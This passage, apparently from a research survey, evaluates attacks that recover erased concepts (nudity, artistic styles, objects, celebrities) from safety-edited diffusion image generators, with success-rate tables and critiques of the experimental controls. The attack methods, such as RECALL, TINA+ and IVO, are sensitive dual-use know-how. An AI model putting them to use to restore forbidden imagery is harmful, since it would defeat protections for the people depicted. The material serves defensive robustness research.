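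So far this protection seems limited to nudity. Against SalUn, concept inversion recovered the tench in 58% of cases. Against DUO, it succeeded 65% to 92% of the time across the four categories in the *SuMa* experiments. *SuMa* suggests that such training works for nudity because nude and dressed people differ clearly enough, whereas Grumpy Cat and an ordinary cat do not. Miksa and colleagues' attack results for BARRIER are also for nudity, so they don't show whether it would do better on a named character or a face.

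Pham and colleagues tried another way to make erasure less dependent on particular inputs. Their task-vector method fine-tunes the model and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. They tested it on a toy generator of handwritten digits whose prompt was just eight numbers, small enough to search on a grid. With five possible values for each number, for example, there are $5^8 = 390{,}625$ prompts to check. When they erased the digit 0 by retraining the model on that digit's own prompt, other prompts still produced it with high probability. Subtracting a task vector lowered the success of even the best prompt they found. Such a search isn't feasible on Stable Diffusion. Subtracting too strongly also damages the rest of the model.

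Resistance to concept inversion doesn't guarantee resistance to prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against BARRIER 37.89% of the time, almost three times as often as concept inversion, and it also did better than concept inversion against SalUn. Although learned embeddings cover a larger space than words, concept inversion, as Pham and colleagues designed it, learns only one vector for the whole concept, while UnlearnDiffAtk chooses several tokens and searches again for each test prompt. An attacker with the weights could combine these advantages by learning several vectors for each prompt, so even the low rates for BARRIER and STEREO may understate what such an attacker could achieve.

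## Whether protection extends to input images and starting noise

Learned embeddings get past AdvUnlearn, RACE and S-GRACE, but they still reach the denoiser through its text conditioning. An attacker can also leave the prompt unchanged or empty and control the denoiser's starting point instead, by supplying an image or setting the starting noise. Robust erasers that use a text-based inner attack are not trained against these attacks. These attacks are also a fairer test of STEREO than concept inversion, which STEREO trains against.

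### An optimised picture beside an ordinary prompt

*Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced RECALL, an image-conditioned attack that leaves the user's prompt unchanged. The attacker needs white-box access to the erased model and one reference picture of the concept, which can come from the internet. Unlike P4D, RECALL does not need a copy of the original model.

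RECALL first mixes a little of the reference picture with a lot of random noise, then encodes both the mixture and the reference as latents. It adds the same noise to each latent and has the erased model predict that noise. Then it adjusts the mixture's latent to bring the two predictions together:

$$\min_{z^{\text{adv}}}\; \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{ref}}, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{adv}}, c, t)\rVert_2^2$$

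Here $c$ is the embedding of the unmodified prompt, and both predictions come from the erased model. At intervals, the attack also blends a little more of the reference into the mixture. The image decoder then turns the finished latent into a picture, and the attacker submits the picture with the prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods, including AdvUnlearn, RECE and Receler but not STEREO, on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. They also tried simpler inputs: the prompt alone, the reference picture alone, the prompt with a picture of random noise, and the prompt with the unmodified reference picture. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for nudity on 142 prompts.

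| Input or attack | ESD | UCE | AdvUnlearn | Average of ten erasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 10.56 | 8.45 | 1.41 | 24.30 |
| Reference picture alone | 0.00 | 11.97 | 4.23 | 9.01 |
| Prompt and random noise | 0.70 | 2.82 | 0.70 | 10.49 |
| Prompt and reference picture | 13.38 | 17.61 | 7.04 | 27.74 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 51.41 | 70.42 | 8.45 | 63.87 |
| Concept inversion | 59.15 | 40.14 | 37.32 | 50.42 |
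| RECALL | 71.83 | 76.76 | 60.56 | 80.77 |

None of the three robust erasers resisted RECALL well. Against RECE and Receler, it succeeded on roughly 60% to 79% of prompts, compared with at most about 20% when the prompt was paired with the unmodified reference picture. AdvUnlearn did even worse on another set of 128 nudity prompts, where RECALL succeeded 82.81% of the time and the unmodified reference picture never did.

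The gap between RECALL and UnlearnDiffAtk on AdvUnlearn is probably smaller than these results suggest. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on only 8.45% of prompts here, but AdvUnlearn's developers and Xiang's group both found rates above 20% with the same number of nudity prompts. Concept inversion also did worse here than in the independent tests, where it succeeded 58% to 77% of the time. On those figures, an optimised image is about as effective against AdvUnlearn as a learned embedding, and both are far more effective than a prompt.

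The loss doesn't fully explain why RECALL works. The reference picture would bring the loss to zero, yet submitting it with the prompt succeeded only 27.74% of the time on average. Two likely reasons RECALL does better are the noise in its starting mixture, which Liu and colleagues added to give the prompt more influence, and its greater number of tries. RECALL checks for the concept as it goes and stops at the first success, while the unmodified picture seems to get a single try. If each try with that picture had an independent 7.04% chance against AdvUnlearn, twenty tries would produce at least one success about 77% of the time. Tries on the same prompt are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the comparison still needs a baseline with as many tries as the attack.

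RECALL also worked on styles and objects, with success rates against ESD of 92% for Van Gogh and 96% for churches, and against UCE of 100% and 68%. Without the step that blends in the reference image during the attack, these rates fell to 52% and 74% for ESD, and to 68% and 34% for UCE. The attack worked with different references, as three others for nudity gave success rates between 72% and 87% against ESD. Its outputs were also more varied than those made from the reference alone. On a measure of how different the generated pictures look from one another, RECALL's nudity pictures from UCE scored 0.42, compared with 0.46 for pictures made from the prompt alone and 0.20 for pictures made from the reference alone.

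### From a picture back to its starting noise

A starting-noise attack requires finding noise from which the model generates the erased concept. The usual tool is DDIM inversion, which tries to run the deterministic DDIM sampler backwards from an image to its starting noise. People also use it to edit real photographs, by recovering a photograph's noise and then generating the image again with a changed prompt.

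Rearranging the DDIM step gives the noisier latent $z_t$ in terms of the cleaner one $z_{t-1}$:

$$z_t = a_t\, z_{t-1} + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$$

$$a_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}, \qquad b_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t} - a_t\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}$$

Because $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation, computing it requires the model's noise prediction at $z_t$, which is not yet known. Standard inversion uses the prediction at $z_{t-1}$ instead, assuming that neighbouring latents get similar predictions. This introduces a small error at every step, and the errors add up.

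Rusanovsky and colleagues had already applied inversion to erased models in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024). Xiang and colleagues found that standard inversion has two problems on erased models. If the prompt names the erased concept, the model pushes away from it during inversion too. An empty prompt avoids this, but the errors grow. On a model with Van Gogh's style erased, inversion with an empty prompt recovered the rough layout of a painting but lost much of the brushwork.

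### Dropping the prompt and keeping it

TINA, the attack that Xiang and colleagues propose, uses an empty prompt and corrects the errors. At each step it takes the standard estimate of $z_t$ as a first guess and then improves it by gradient descent until the two sides of the equation agree:

$$\min_{z_t}\; \lVert a_t\, z_{t-1} + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) - z_t\rVert_2^2$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt. When the attack reaches pure noise, it runs the erased model forwards from there, again with an empty prompt, and should get the original picture back. The attacker needs the erased model's weights and a picture of the concept. In the experiments, the pictures came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

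An empty prompt also disables guidance, because the predictions with and without the prompt are then identical and there is no difference to amplify. TINA therefore avoids ESD's main defence, the amplified push away from the concept.

Correcting the errors made the attack succeed much more often. On a model from which ESD had erased the tench, standard inversion with the concept's name in the prompt succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 46% for TINA with too few correction steps and 70% for the full attack. EasyInv, a recent general-purpose inversion method, succeeded only 24% of the time on the same model with an empty prompt.

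IVO, from Li and colleagues, keeps the prompt. It inverts a reference picture to get a first starting noise $\hat z_T$, then adjusts the noise $z$ that the erased model will start from. The aim is to make the erased model's predictions match those of the original model:

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z, c, t)\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(\hat z_T, \varnothing, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z, \varnothing, t)\rVert_2^2$$

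The first term compares the two models' predictions made with the prompt, where $z_T$ is a starting noise for the original model. The second compares their predictions made without the prompt and keeps $z$ close in content to the reference picture. To save computation, the attack evaluates the loss at a single time step midway through the process. It also stores every noise that works and tries it again on later prompts.

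IVO therefore needs the original model or a good stand-in. When Li and colleagues used an ESD-erased model in place of the original, the attack still succeeded against AdvUnlearn 92% of the time, but the rate fell to 34% with STEREO as the stand-in and 18% with RECE. This need would be an obstacle if a company released only an erased version of its model, but Stable Diffusion's original weights are public.

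The table gives the two attacks' success rates in per cent. A dash means no test of that attack was published for that eraser and concept.

| Erased concept | Eraser | IVO (prompt kept) | TINA (empty prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 92.0 | 82.39 |
| | SalUn | 16.0 | 71.13 |
| | RECE | 86.0 | 80.28 |
| | STEREO | 86.0 | 80.99 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 70.0 | 78.87 |
| Van Gogh | ESD | 90.0 | 70.0 |
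| | RECE | 96.0 | 74.0 |
| | STEREO | 62.0 | 44.0 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 90.0 | 70.0 |
| Tench | ESD | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| | SalUn | 2.0 | 72.0 |
| | STEREO | 12.0 | 72.0 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 2.0 | – |

For nudity, the robust erasers' protection nearly vanishes. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded three times as often on ESD as on STEREO, but in the same experiments, TINA's success counts on ESD, RECE, STEREO and AdvUnlearn were all within five images of one another out of 142. IVO gives a similar result for RECE and STEREO, though its success rates for nudity depend heavily on the prompts. In a separate test, IVO succeeded on 98% of prompts from the strict selection used for the table but only 60% of I2P prompts.

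The AdvUnlearn result was predictable, because AdvUnlearn keeps the original denoiser and modifies only the text encoder, which TINA uses only to encode an empty string. RECE and STEREO change the denoiser, so their results are more informative. For nudity, that change made little difference to either attack.

STEREO did better on style. TINA succeeded on 44% of Van Gogh pictures for STEREO and at least 70% for the other seven erasers in that test. With 50 pictures per eraser, that gap is too large to put down to chance. When TINA failed against STEREO, the composition came back but the brushwork and colours did not. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's training disturbed the model's internal representation of the style, and that a style may be easier to disrupt than an object because the model stores it more diffusely. IVO, a quite different search from another group, also had its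 lowest Van Gogh success rate, 62%, against STEREO. That agreement is the best evidence so far that training against text attacks can give some protection against non-text attacks. But both rates are still high for an eraser that prompt attacks hardly ever beat on this concept.

On the tench, IVO succeeded 12% of the time against STEREO and 2% against SalUn, while TINA succeeded 72% of the time against both. The prompt is one plausible cause of the gap. IVO's noise has to overcome a prompt that the erased model has learned to resist, and for a fish that resistance may be too strong. IVO's success rate of only 2% against AdvUnlearn fits this explanation, because AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged. The attacks also have different goals, since TINA tries to reproduce one particular picture, whereas IVO's pictures have to follow a new prompt and only partly resemble the reference.

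IVO's results on other objects were mixed. For parachutes, it succeeded 100% of the time against ESD, 74% against AdvUnlearn and 62% against RECE. For garbage trucks, it succeeded 96% of the time against ESD but 46% against RECE. Since ESD has no inner attack, these gaps suggest that robust erasers resist IVO somewhat for objects.

IVO can work without a picture of the concept, but it works better with one. When searching for nudity, it had an 84% success rate starting from a nude picture, 68% from random noise, and 62% from a harmless picture. Starting from random noise took about two and a half times as many iterations as starting from a nude picture. TINA can't run without a target picture, because the picture defines what it searches for. TINA's nearly uniform success rates could mean that the knowledge survives almost everywhere, or that an unconstrained search can make nearly any denoiser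 reproduce a picture. The random-model control in TINA+ makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

### Probes with little or no optimisation

Lu and colleagues used probes that involve no gradient search. They tested erasure methods including RECE and STEREO, but not AdvUnlearn, on ten objects and three artistic styles.

Their noise probe adds random noise after every denoising step, in larger amounts than ordinary samplers use. An eraser may have moved the usual denoising path away from the concept without removing the concept from nearby latents, which the added noise could reach. They ran the probe at seven noise levels and kept the image that best matched the concept according to CLIP.

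In the completion probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps to start a picture of the concept, and the erased model finishes it. In the inpainting probe, the erased model fills in the masked part of a picture of the concept. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the concept, with two other tests from the same experiments for comparison.

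| Test | UCE | ESD-u | RECE | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name as prompt | 4.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Extra noise | 21.9 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 2.67 |
| Completion from step 5 | 42.7 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Completion from step 10 | 62.1 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Inpainting | 69.1 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 61.7 |

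RECE appeared strong against UnlearnDiffAtk, but the noise probe, which uses no optimisation, recovered the erased concept almost twice as often. When the original model ran the first tenth of the steps and RECE ran the rest, more than a third of the images showed the erased concept, close to the rate for UCE. RECE is built on UCE, so its inner attack seems to have added little protection here.

STEREO was far more resistant. The noise probe hardly ever succeeded, and completion from step 5 succeeded 3.2% of the time. From step 10 the rate rose to 21.2%, compared with 78.0% when the original model finished its own pictures. The inner attack is not necessarily the reason, because gradient ascent, which trains against no attack, resisted completion even better, and both methods considerably damage unrelated concepts. In one example, though, the noise probe brought back a church from STEREO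 using a prompt and seed on which concept inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

The inpainting rates are much less useful, because the classifier is applied to the whole picture, including the part that was never masked. Gradient ascent scored 61.7% even though it filled the gaps with little that resembled the concept. CLIP scores computed only inside the mask are a better guide. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, RECE 26.3 and STEREO 22.7, so RECE was again close to UCE, and STEREO was again more resistant than RECE.

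Changing the sampler alone brought back the erased concept in some models. With the deterministic sampler, ESD-u almost never produced the concept when prompted with its name. A sampler that adds the usual amount of fresh noise raised the rate to about 13%, and the extra noise doubled it. Part of the rise may come from keeping the best of several pictures. Still, anyone who runs an erased model can change the sampler with a single setting, so developers should at least report how their method performs with common samplers.

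In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased ten everyday categories, such as aeroplanes, with ESD, UCE and Receler. They then tried to bring the categories back with text prompts, embeddings learned from a single reference picture, and starting noise recovered by DDIM inversion, using an object detector to count how often each category reappeared. They paired the recovered noise with four prompts: an empty one, the word "image", the word "object" and the concept's name.

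The embedding and noise tests each have a white-box version, in which the attacker learns the embedding or inverts the picture on the erased model itself. In the black-box version, the attacker does this on an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion and transfers the result to the erased model. This requires more access than "black-box" usually implies, because the attacker must still be able to feed an embedding or a latent into the erased model, and few hosted services allow either.

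Receler held up against adversarial text prompts from Ring-A-Bell. The erased categories reappeared in 15.0% of its images with ordinary prompts and 14.8% with Ring-A-Bell prompts, while ESD's rate rose from 26.5% to 66.7%. Weng and colleagues report white-box rates above 90% using learned embeddings and inverted noise with an empty prompt. They take this as a sign that erasure disrupts the link between text and image without removing the concept. They limit that figure to erasers without adversarial training, so it covers ESD and UCE but not Receler.

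### What a service exposes, and defences beyond text

Defenders can again reply that a service that accepts only typed prompts exposes none of these inputs. For such a service, a high attack success rate under TINA does not count against AdvUnlearn.

The reply applies to fewer services than it once did because, as Weng and colleagues point out, image editing and personalised generation, in which users supply their own pictures, are now ordinary uses of these models. To use RECALL on an editing service, an attacker must first optimise a picture with white-box access to a model. Liu and colleagues leave transfer to models that the attacker cannot inspect for future work. But if the service runs a publicly released erased model, the attacker can download a copy, optimise the picture there and upload it to the service.

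Attackers can sometimes supply starting noise through an input image too. Li and colleagues decoded successful starting latents into noisy-looking pictures and gave them, together with prompts, to three newer generators that they had not attacked directly. All three were protected by SLD, which steers sampling away from unsafe content. The attack succeeded 48% of the time on SDXL, 60% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 76% on Flux. There are no matching rates for the prompts alone, so it is unclear how much the pictures contributed. Ring-A-Bell's prompts did about as well on the first two models and better on Flux. Even so, a service can't assume that hiding the noise setting stops users from influencing where generation starts.

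The reply does not help against someone who has the weights. The only options then are to defend more than the text input or to withhold the model.

IRECE, which Weng and colleagues propose alongside their benchmark, works while the picture forms and needs no retraining. At one chosen step it runs the latent through the original model together with the concept's name, and adds up the cross-attention maps to see which regions respond to that name. Regions above a threshold make up a mask $M$, and the method replaces the latent there with fresh noise $\xi$:

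$$z_t^* = (1 - M)\odot z_t + M \odot \xi$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication location by location, so everything outside the mask stays unchanged. The erased model then continues from $z_t^*$. IRECE is designed to remove the concept at the same point whether it entered the latent through a prompt, an embedding or chosen noise, so it depends less on the form of the attack than an eraser trained on text does.

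IRECE's best reported result is a reduction of up to 40% in how often the concept reappears under white-box latent inversion with an empty prompt. If the rate started above 90%, about half the pictures would still show the concept. The tests also did not include an attacker who knew about IRECE. In the white-box tests, the attacker inverts the picture on the erased model without IRECE in place. An adaptive attack might raise the rate again by optimising the noise with the masking step included, or by finding pictures of the concept to which the original model's attention responds weakly.

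IRECE also suits a hosted service much better than a released model. It needs the original model to produce the attention maps, so a developer who released IRECE with the weights would have to release the model that erasure was meant to replace. And because IRECE is a step added to the sampling code, anyone who runs the code can delete it, just as they can delete a filter.

VisualErase, published in October 2026, avoids that problem by changing the weights so that generation paths leading to the concept end at edited pictures instead. No attack in its tests succeeded more than 8% of the time, far below the success rates of IVO and TINA against erasers trained on text. This is the strongest reported result for a defence that covers more than the prompt.

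Some of the low rates are weaker evidence than others. DDIM inversion takes a picture of the concept and finds a path that ends there, and VisualErase trains on paths of that kind. Its resistance to an inversion attack could therefore be real but partly a result of training on similar paths, like STEREO's resistance to concept inversion. A test less like its training would search from random noise, as IVO did in its 68% result, or optimise an input picture through the finished VisualErase model, as RECALL does. The attacker should also know how the training pictures were edited and choose references unlike them. If the rates stayed near zero under those conditions, VisualErase would have a much better claim to robustness against unseen attacks than any eraser trained only on text.

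## Whether these attacks recover the concept or supply it

RECALL and TINA start from a picture of the erased concept, and IVO usually does too. The input may therefore already contain the concept, and an erased model that returns the picture might only be copying it, without having retained the concept.

The attack in *REFORGE* (2026) makes the worry concrete. It starts from a rough, stroke-based picture and adjusts its latent $z^{\text{adv}}$ to match the latent of a reference picture that shows the concept:

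$$\min_{z^{\text{adv}}}\; \frac{1}{n}\lVert z^{\text{ref}} - z^{\text{adv}}\rVert_2^2$$

A mask concentrates the changes in regions relevant to the concept. The image encoder of a separate stand-in model computes both latents, so this loss does not depend on the erased model, and minimising it can only make the input more like the reference. Liu and colleagues compute RECALL's loss from the erased model's own predictions, but minimising that loss also makes the input more like a reference picture.

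Inversion attacks face the same objection. In March 2026, Xiang and colleagues called a successful TINA reconstruction "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists. By August, in their paper on TINA+, an improved attack, they had found that TINA could also reconstruct pictures from an untrained denoiser with random weights.

### Why an ignorant denoiser can return a picture

At each step, TINA solves $z_t = a_t z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)$ for a noisier latent $z_t$. This equation is the sampler's own step rearranged, so if TINA solves it exactly at every step, the sampler retraces the path back to the original picture. This works even if the denoiser's predictions are completely wrong, as long as they are the same in both directions.

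Suppose a denoiser always predicts zero noise. Each inversion step then multiplies the latent by $a_t$, and the final "noise" is $\sqrt{\alpha_T}\,z_0$. With $\alpha_T = 0.005$, that is the original latent at about 7% of its strength. The sampler divides by the same factors and restores the picture exactly, although the denoiser has contributed nothing. The noise can hold the whole picture because in Stable Diffusion 1.4 it consists of $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ numbers, as many as the clean latent.

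Trained denoisers do better, but the noise they recover still contains some information about the picture. *There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) compared noise from standard DDIM inversion with random noise. In SDXL, a newer version of Stable Diffusion, the strongest correlations between nearby values averaged 0.155 in the inverted noise and 0.036 in random noise. In several models, the coarse outline of the pictured object was visible in the inverted noise. The paper traced these patterns to the first inversion steps, where the model predicts noise poorly in smooth areas such as sky. Replacing those steps with random noise largely removed the correlations.

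### The random-denoiser control

A negative control is the same attack run on a model that cannot have learned the concept. Xiang and colleagues ran one on a random denoiser, with 50 target pictures for each of two concepts. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA, with random noise replacing the first steps | 28 | 60 |
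| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

The TINA row undermines some of the earlier attack's results. For Van Gogh, TINA succeeded 70% of the time against ESD and AdvUnlearn and 44% against STEREO, compared with 60% against a model that had learned nothing. With 50 pictures per model, the gap between 60% and 70% could easily be chance, and STEREO's rate is below 60%. These figures are therefore very weak evidence that the erased models retained the style. STEREO's rate may be lower only because its denoiser is harder to invert.

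### The energy test

The zero-noise example suggests how to spot such false reconstructions, because the "noise" it produces is far too faint. Xiang and colleagues measure this with the latent's energy, the sum of its squared values, and compare it with the energy that genuine noising would give. Adding random noise $\epsilon$ to a clean latent $z_0$ gives $z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, and squaring this gives

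$$\lVert z_t\rVert^2 = \alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + 2\sqrt{\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)}\;z_0^\top\epsilon + (1-\alpha_t)\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2$$

The middle term averages zero, because random noise is as likely to point along the picture as against it. Each of the $D$ values in $\epsilon$ has an average square of 1, so $\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2$ averages $D$. The expected energy $m_t$ and its variance $v_t$ are therefore

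$$m_t = \alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha_t)D$$

$$v_t = 2(1-\alpha_t)^2 D + 4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\lVert z_0\rVert^2$$

The energy score $r_t = (\lVert z_t\rVert^2 - m_t)/\sqrt{v_t}$ is the number of standard deviations between the observed energy and the expected energy.

In an invented example, a clean latent has energy 12,000 at a step where $\alpha_t = 0.25$. The expected energy is $0.25 \times 12{,}000 + 0.75 \times 16{,}384 = 15{,}288$, with a standard deviation of about 166. A latent with energy 14,700 scores about −3.6, a little low. The denoiser that always predicts zero gives an energy of $0.25 \times 12{,}000 = 3{,}000$, for a score of about −74. Xiang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in the random denoiser, where energy fell during inversion when it should have risen.

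TINA+ adds a penalty to TINA's loss at each step:

$$\max(0,\; -r_t - 10)^2$$

The penalty is zero unless the energy is more than ten standard deviations too low. In the example, the first latent gets no penalty and the second gets a penalty of about 4,100. TINA+ also replaces the first tenth of the inversion steps with random noise, much as Staniszewski and colleagues do. That change alone left false successes on the random denoiser, and adding the penalty eliminated them.

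TINA+ still often succeeded on erased models. The table gives its success rates in per cent. Xiang and colleagues did not test RECE on objects.

| Erased concept | ESD | RECE | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 86.44 | 93.22 | 92.37 | 97.46 |
| Van Gogh | 60 | 72 | 68 | 46 |
| Church | 90 | – | 92 | 78 |
| Garbage truck | 74 | – | 80 | 66 |
| Parachute | 84 | – | 88 | 80 |
| Tench | 64 | – | 80 | 66 |

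STEREO also failed to stop TINA+ from recovering celebrities. The attack succeeded on 94% of pictures for Taylor Swift, 64% for Adam Lambert and 46% for Elon Musk, while five prompt attacks succeeded on none.

TINA+ has higher nudity rates than TINA, but it may not be a stronger attack. TINA's rates are consistent with a set of 142 images, and TINA+'s rates with a set of 118. For STEREO, TINA's 80.99% and TINA+'s 97.46% would both be 115 successes.

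### How far the control answers the objection

The best argument for TINA+ comes from comparing its Van Gogh results with TINA's. TINA+'s changes cut the random denoiser's result from 60% to 0% but barely affected the results for AdvUnlearn, which went from 70% to 68%, or STEREO, which went from 44% to 46%. The erased models' results therefore do not depend on the collapsed paths that produced the random denoiser's 60%.

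However, Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty after seeing how the random denoiser produced false successes, so the 0% result shows only that the penalty works in the case it was built for. It does not show whether the penalty would also prevent false successes with other models that lack the concept. A random denoiser is an easy case because it cannot denoise anything.

A stricter control would be a competent model trained without the concept. It would probably predict noise of about the right size for any ordinary picture, so the latent's energy would stay normal whether or not the model had learned what the picture showed. The energy test checks only the overall size of a latent, and a latent of the right size can still contain a copy of the picture. TINA+ might therefore succeed on this model too, and the random denoiser control doesn't show how often it would.

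The control also covers only two of the tested concepts. It leaves out nudity, where TINA+ has its highest rates, and all of the objects. Results for one concept don't reliably predict results for another, since standard inversion on the random denoiser succeeded 48% of the time for Van Gogh and 86% for Taylor Swift. Xiang and colleagues also erased parachutes from PixArt, a generator with a different architecture, and TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases, but this test had no matching control either.

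The TINA+ paper also presents the erased models' internal activity as evidence of residual knowledge. The starting noises that TINA+ found for four objects showed little grouping by object, but the activations they produced inside ESD-erased denoisers formed separate clusters. Residual knowledge could explain these clusters, but a denoiser with no concept of a fish or a church might well have different activity when reconstructing a picture of each. The same plot for a competent model that had never seen the objects would help to distinguish these explanations.

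Training such a model at full size would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to run TINA+ on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with pictures of something invented after the model's training data was collected. If the attack reconstructed them as reliably as it reconstructs erased concepts, its success on erased models would not show that they retain the concept.

### Seed likelihood and scrambled pictures

Rusanovsky and colleagues had already tried to rule out unnatural starting noise. They tested nine erasers, including AdvUnlearn but not STEREO, on six concepts. In their view, a model has forgotten a concept only if no likely starting noise, or seed, gives a good picture of it. They inverted pictures of each concept, with its caption as the prompt, to find a seed for each picture. They then measured how well the model rebuilt the picture from that seed and how likely the seed was under the normal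 distribution from which generation usually starts.

The seed measure compares the erased concept with ordinary photographs:

$$d = \frac{\text{EMD}(\text{seeds of erased-concept pictures},\ \text{random noise})}{\text{EMD}(\text{seeds of ordinary pictures},\ \text{random noise})}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much one distribution must shift to match another, here distributions of likelihood. A ratio near 1 means that seeds for the erased concept are about as typical as seeds for ordinary pictures, while a high ratio would suggest successful erasure. For nudity, the ratio was 1.39 with AdvUnlearn and 1.37 with the original model.

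Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased information persists. But the ratio depends heavily on the kind of picture. In the original model, before any erasure, it ranges from 0.52 for tench to 2.17 for parachutes. Their appendix also shows that the likelihood depends only on the size of the noise vector, so it has the same limitation as the TINA+ energy test.

The reconstruction results could mean either that none of the erasers removed anything or that reconstruction does not depend on the knowledge that erasure targets. The measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two pictures match more closely. For every eraser and concept, average PSNR was within 0.34 decibels of the original model's. For tench, it was 31.41 decibels for all seven erased models and the original.

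A test with a scrambled picture bears more directly on the second explanation. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result on a model with churches erased. They then regenerated the scrambled picture and put the patches back in order. A classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but the picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" fell by only 10%. Some of the church therefore passed through the model in a form the model is unlikely to have learned from ordinary pictures.

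Still, inversion reconstructed the scrambled church poorly, with a PSNR of 15 decibels compared with 26.3 for the unscrambled one. Rusanovsky and colleagues take this, and the scrambled picture's less likely seed, as a sign that inversion is limited enough to be informative. The result suggests that a competent denoiser's knowledge of natural pictures matters, but because a shuffled picture is unlike natural pictures of any kind, it does not show that knowledge of churches matters.

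The scrambled picture's seed also shows a gap in the TINA+ penalty, which applies only to energy that is too low. The seed's reported likelihood puts its energy about seven standard deviations above that of typical random noise, so TINA+ would have accepted it.

### Controls for learned embeddings

Concept inversion also starts from pictures, but it can pass much less information from them to the generator. A learned word embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, compared with 16,384 in the starting noise, and the same embedding has to work with many random draws of noise. The embedding can describe a style or a face but cannot store each generated picture.

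A learned embedding could still introduce something new, which was the original purpose of textual inversion. Pham and colleagues ran two controls to check for this. First, they trained two generators of handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one without the digit 0, and tried to learn an embedding for 0 on each. Second, they tried to learn embeddings for four film characters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. To estimate how often each character had appeared in the training data, they searched a large picture collection. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared in it often, Gwen Stacy rarely, and Spiderman 2099 not at all, because the film that introduced him came out after the collection did.

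In both experiments, the technique worked much worse for concepts that were missing or rare in training. TINA+ lacks this kind of control, in which a competent model has had little or no chance to learn the concept. However, Pham and colleagues report the results only as example pictures. Without a success rate for absent concepts, we can't tell how much of the attack's success on erased models reflects residual knowledge. Spiderman 2099 also looks much like other versions of Spider-Man, so the model may have already learned much of what it needed to generate him.

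Two other results count against the idea that concept inversion simply supplies the concept. The learned embeddings worked in new scenes, where the erased models depicted the concept about as well as the original model did, by CLIP score. The attack's complete failures on Forget-Me-Not also suggest that example pictures alone are not enough for it to succeed, but this evidence is limited because Pham and colleagues found that models on which the attack failed could also draw unrelated things badly.

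### Recovery without a picture

The objection does not apply when the attacker supplies no picture. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) chose prompts that gave no forbidden content with the benchmark's usual seed. They then kept each prompt fixed and drew new random starting noise, with no optimisation. The erased concept returned in up to 55% of pictures, depending on the eraser. The researchers attribute this to training that samples noise uniformly, and so uses most of its few updates on starting points where the concept would not have appeared. Giving more weight to noise that still produced the concept reduced how often it returned by 67.2% on average across four erasers.

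The noise probe that Lu and colleagues used also needs no picture, and it recovered concepts from ESD and RECE but hardly ever from STEREO. The low rate for STEREO suggests that keeping the best of several images produced few false hits. IVO is harder to classify because, even when it starts from random noise, it copies the original model's predictions, which could supply the concept just as a picture could.

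The evidence that ESD and RECE retain residual knowledge does not depend on inversion. AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged, so showing that it retains such knowledge hardly requires an experiment. STEREO is harder to judge. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it on about a quarter of nudity prompts, and a few tokens cannot encode a picture, so STEREO must retain some knowledge of nudity. For styles and objects, prompt attacks and concept inversion rarely succeed against it, and the evidence for substantial residual knowledge comes mostly from attacks that start from a picture or from something the original model produced.

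### What the attacker gains

Whether a model retains a concept is a separate question from whether an attack is useful. TINA+ returns a close copy of a picture the attacker already had, so someone who wanted forbidden pictures would gain almost nothing by running it, even if it proved conclusively that the knowledge remained. Rusanovsky and colleagues state that their method is not meant as an attack.

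RECALL and IVO can produce new pictures that follow a new prompt, and concept inversion can put a person's face into any number of scenes. An attacker gains from this even if part of the concept came from the input. To measure the gain, a tester could count only outputs that show the concept and differ clearly from the reference picture, then run the same attack on a competent model that had never learned the concept. The difference between the two models' rates of such outputs would be the erased model's contribution.

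A company that wants to stop its service from producing new fake pictures of a celebrity should care most about what an attacker gains from an attack, and TINA+ is nearly irrelevant to that goal. But if the company tells the celebrity that it has removed their likeness from the weights, even an attack with no practical use can be a fair test of that claim, provided it has adequate controls.

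## Whether robust erasure survives fine-tuning

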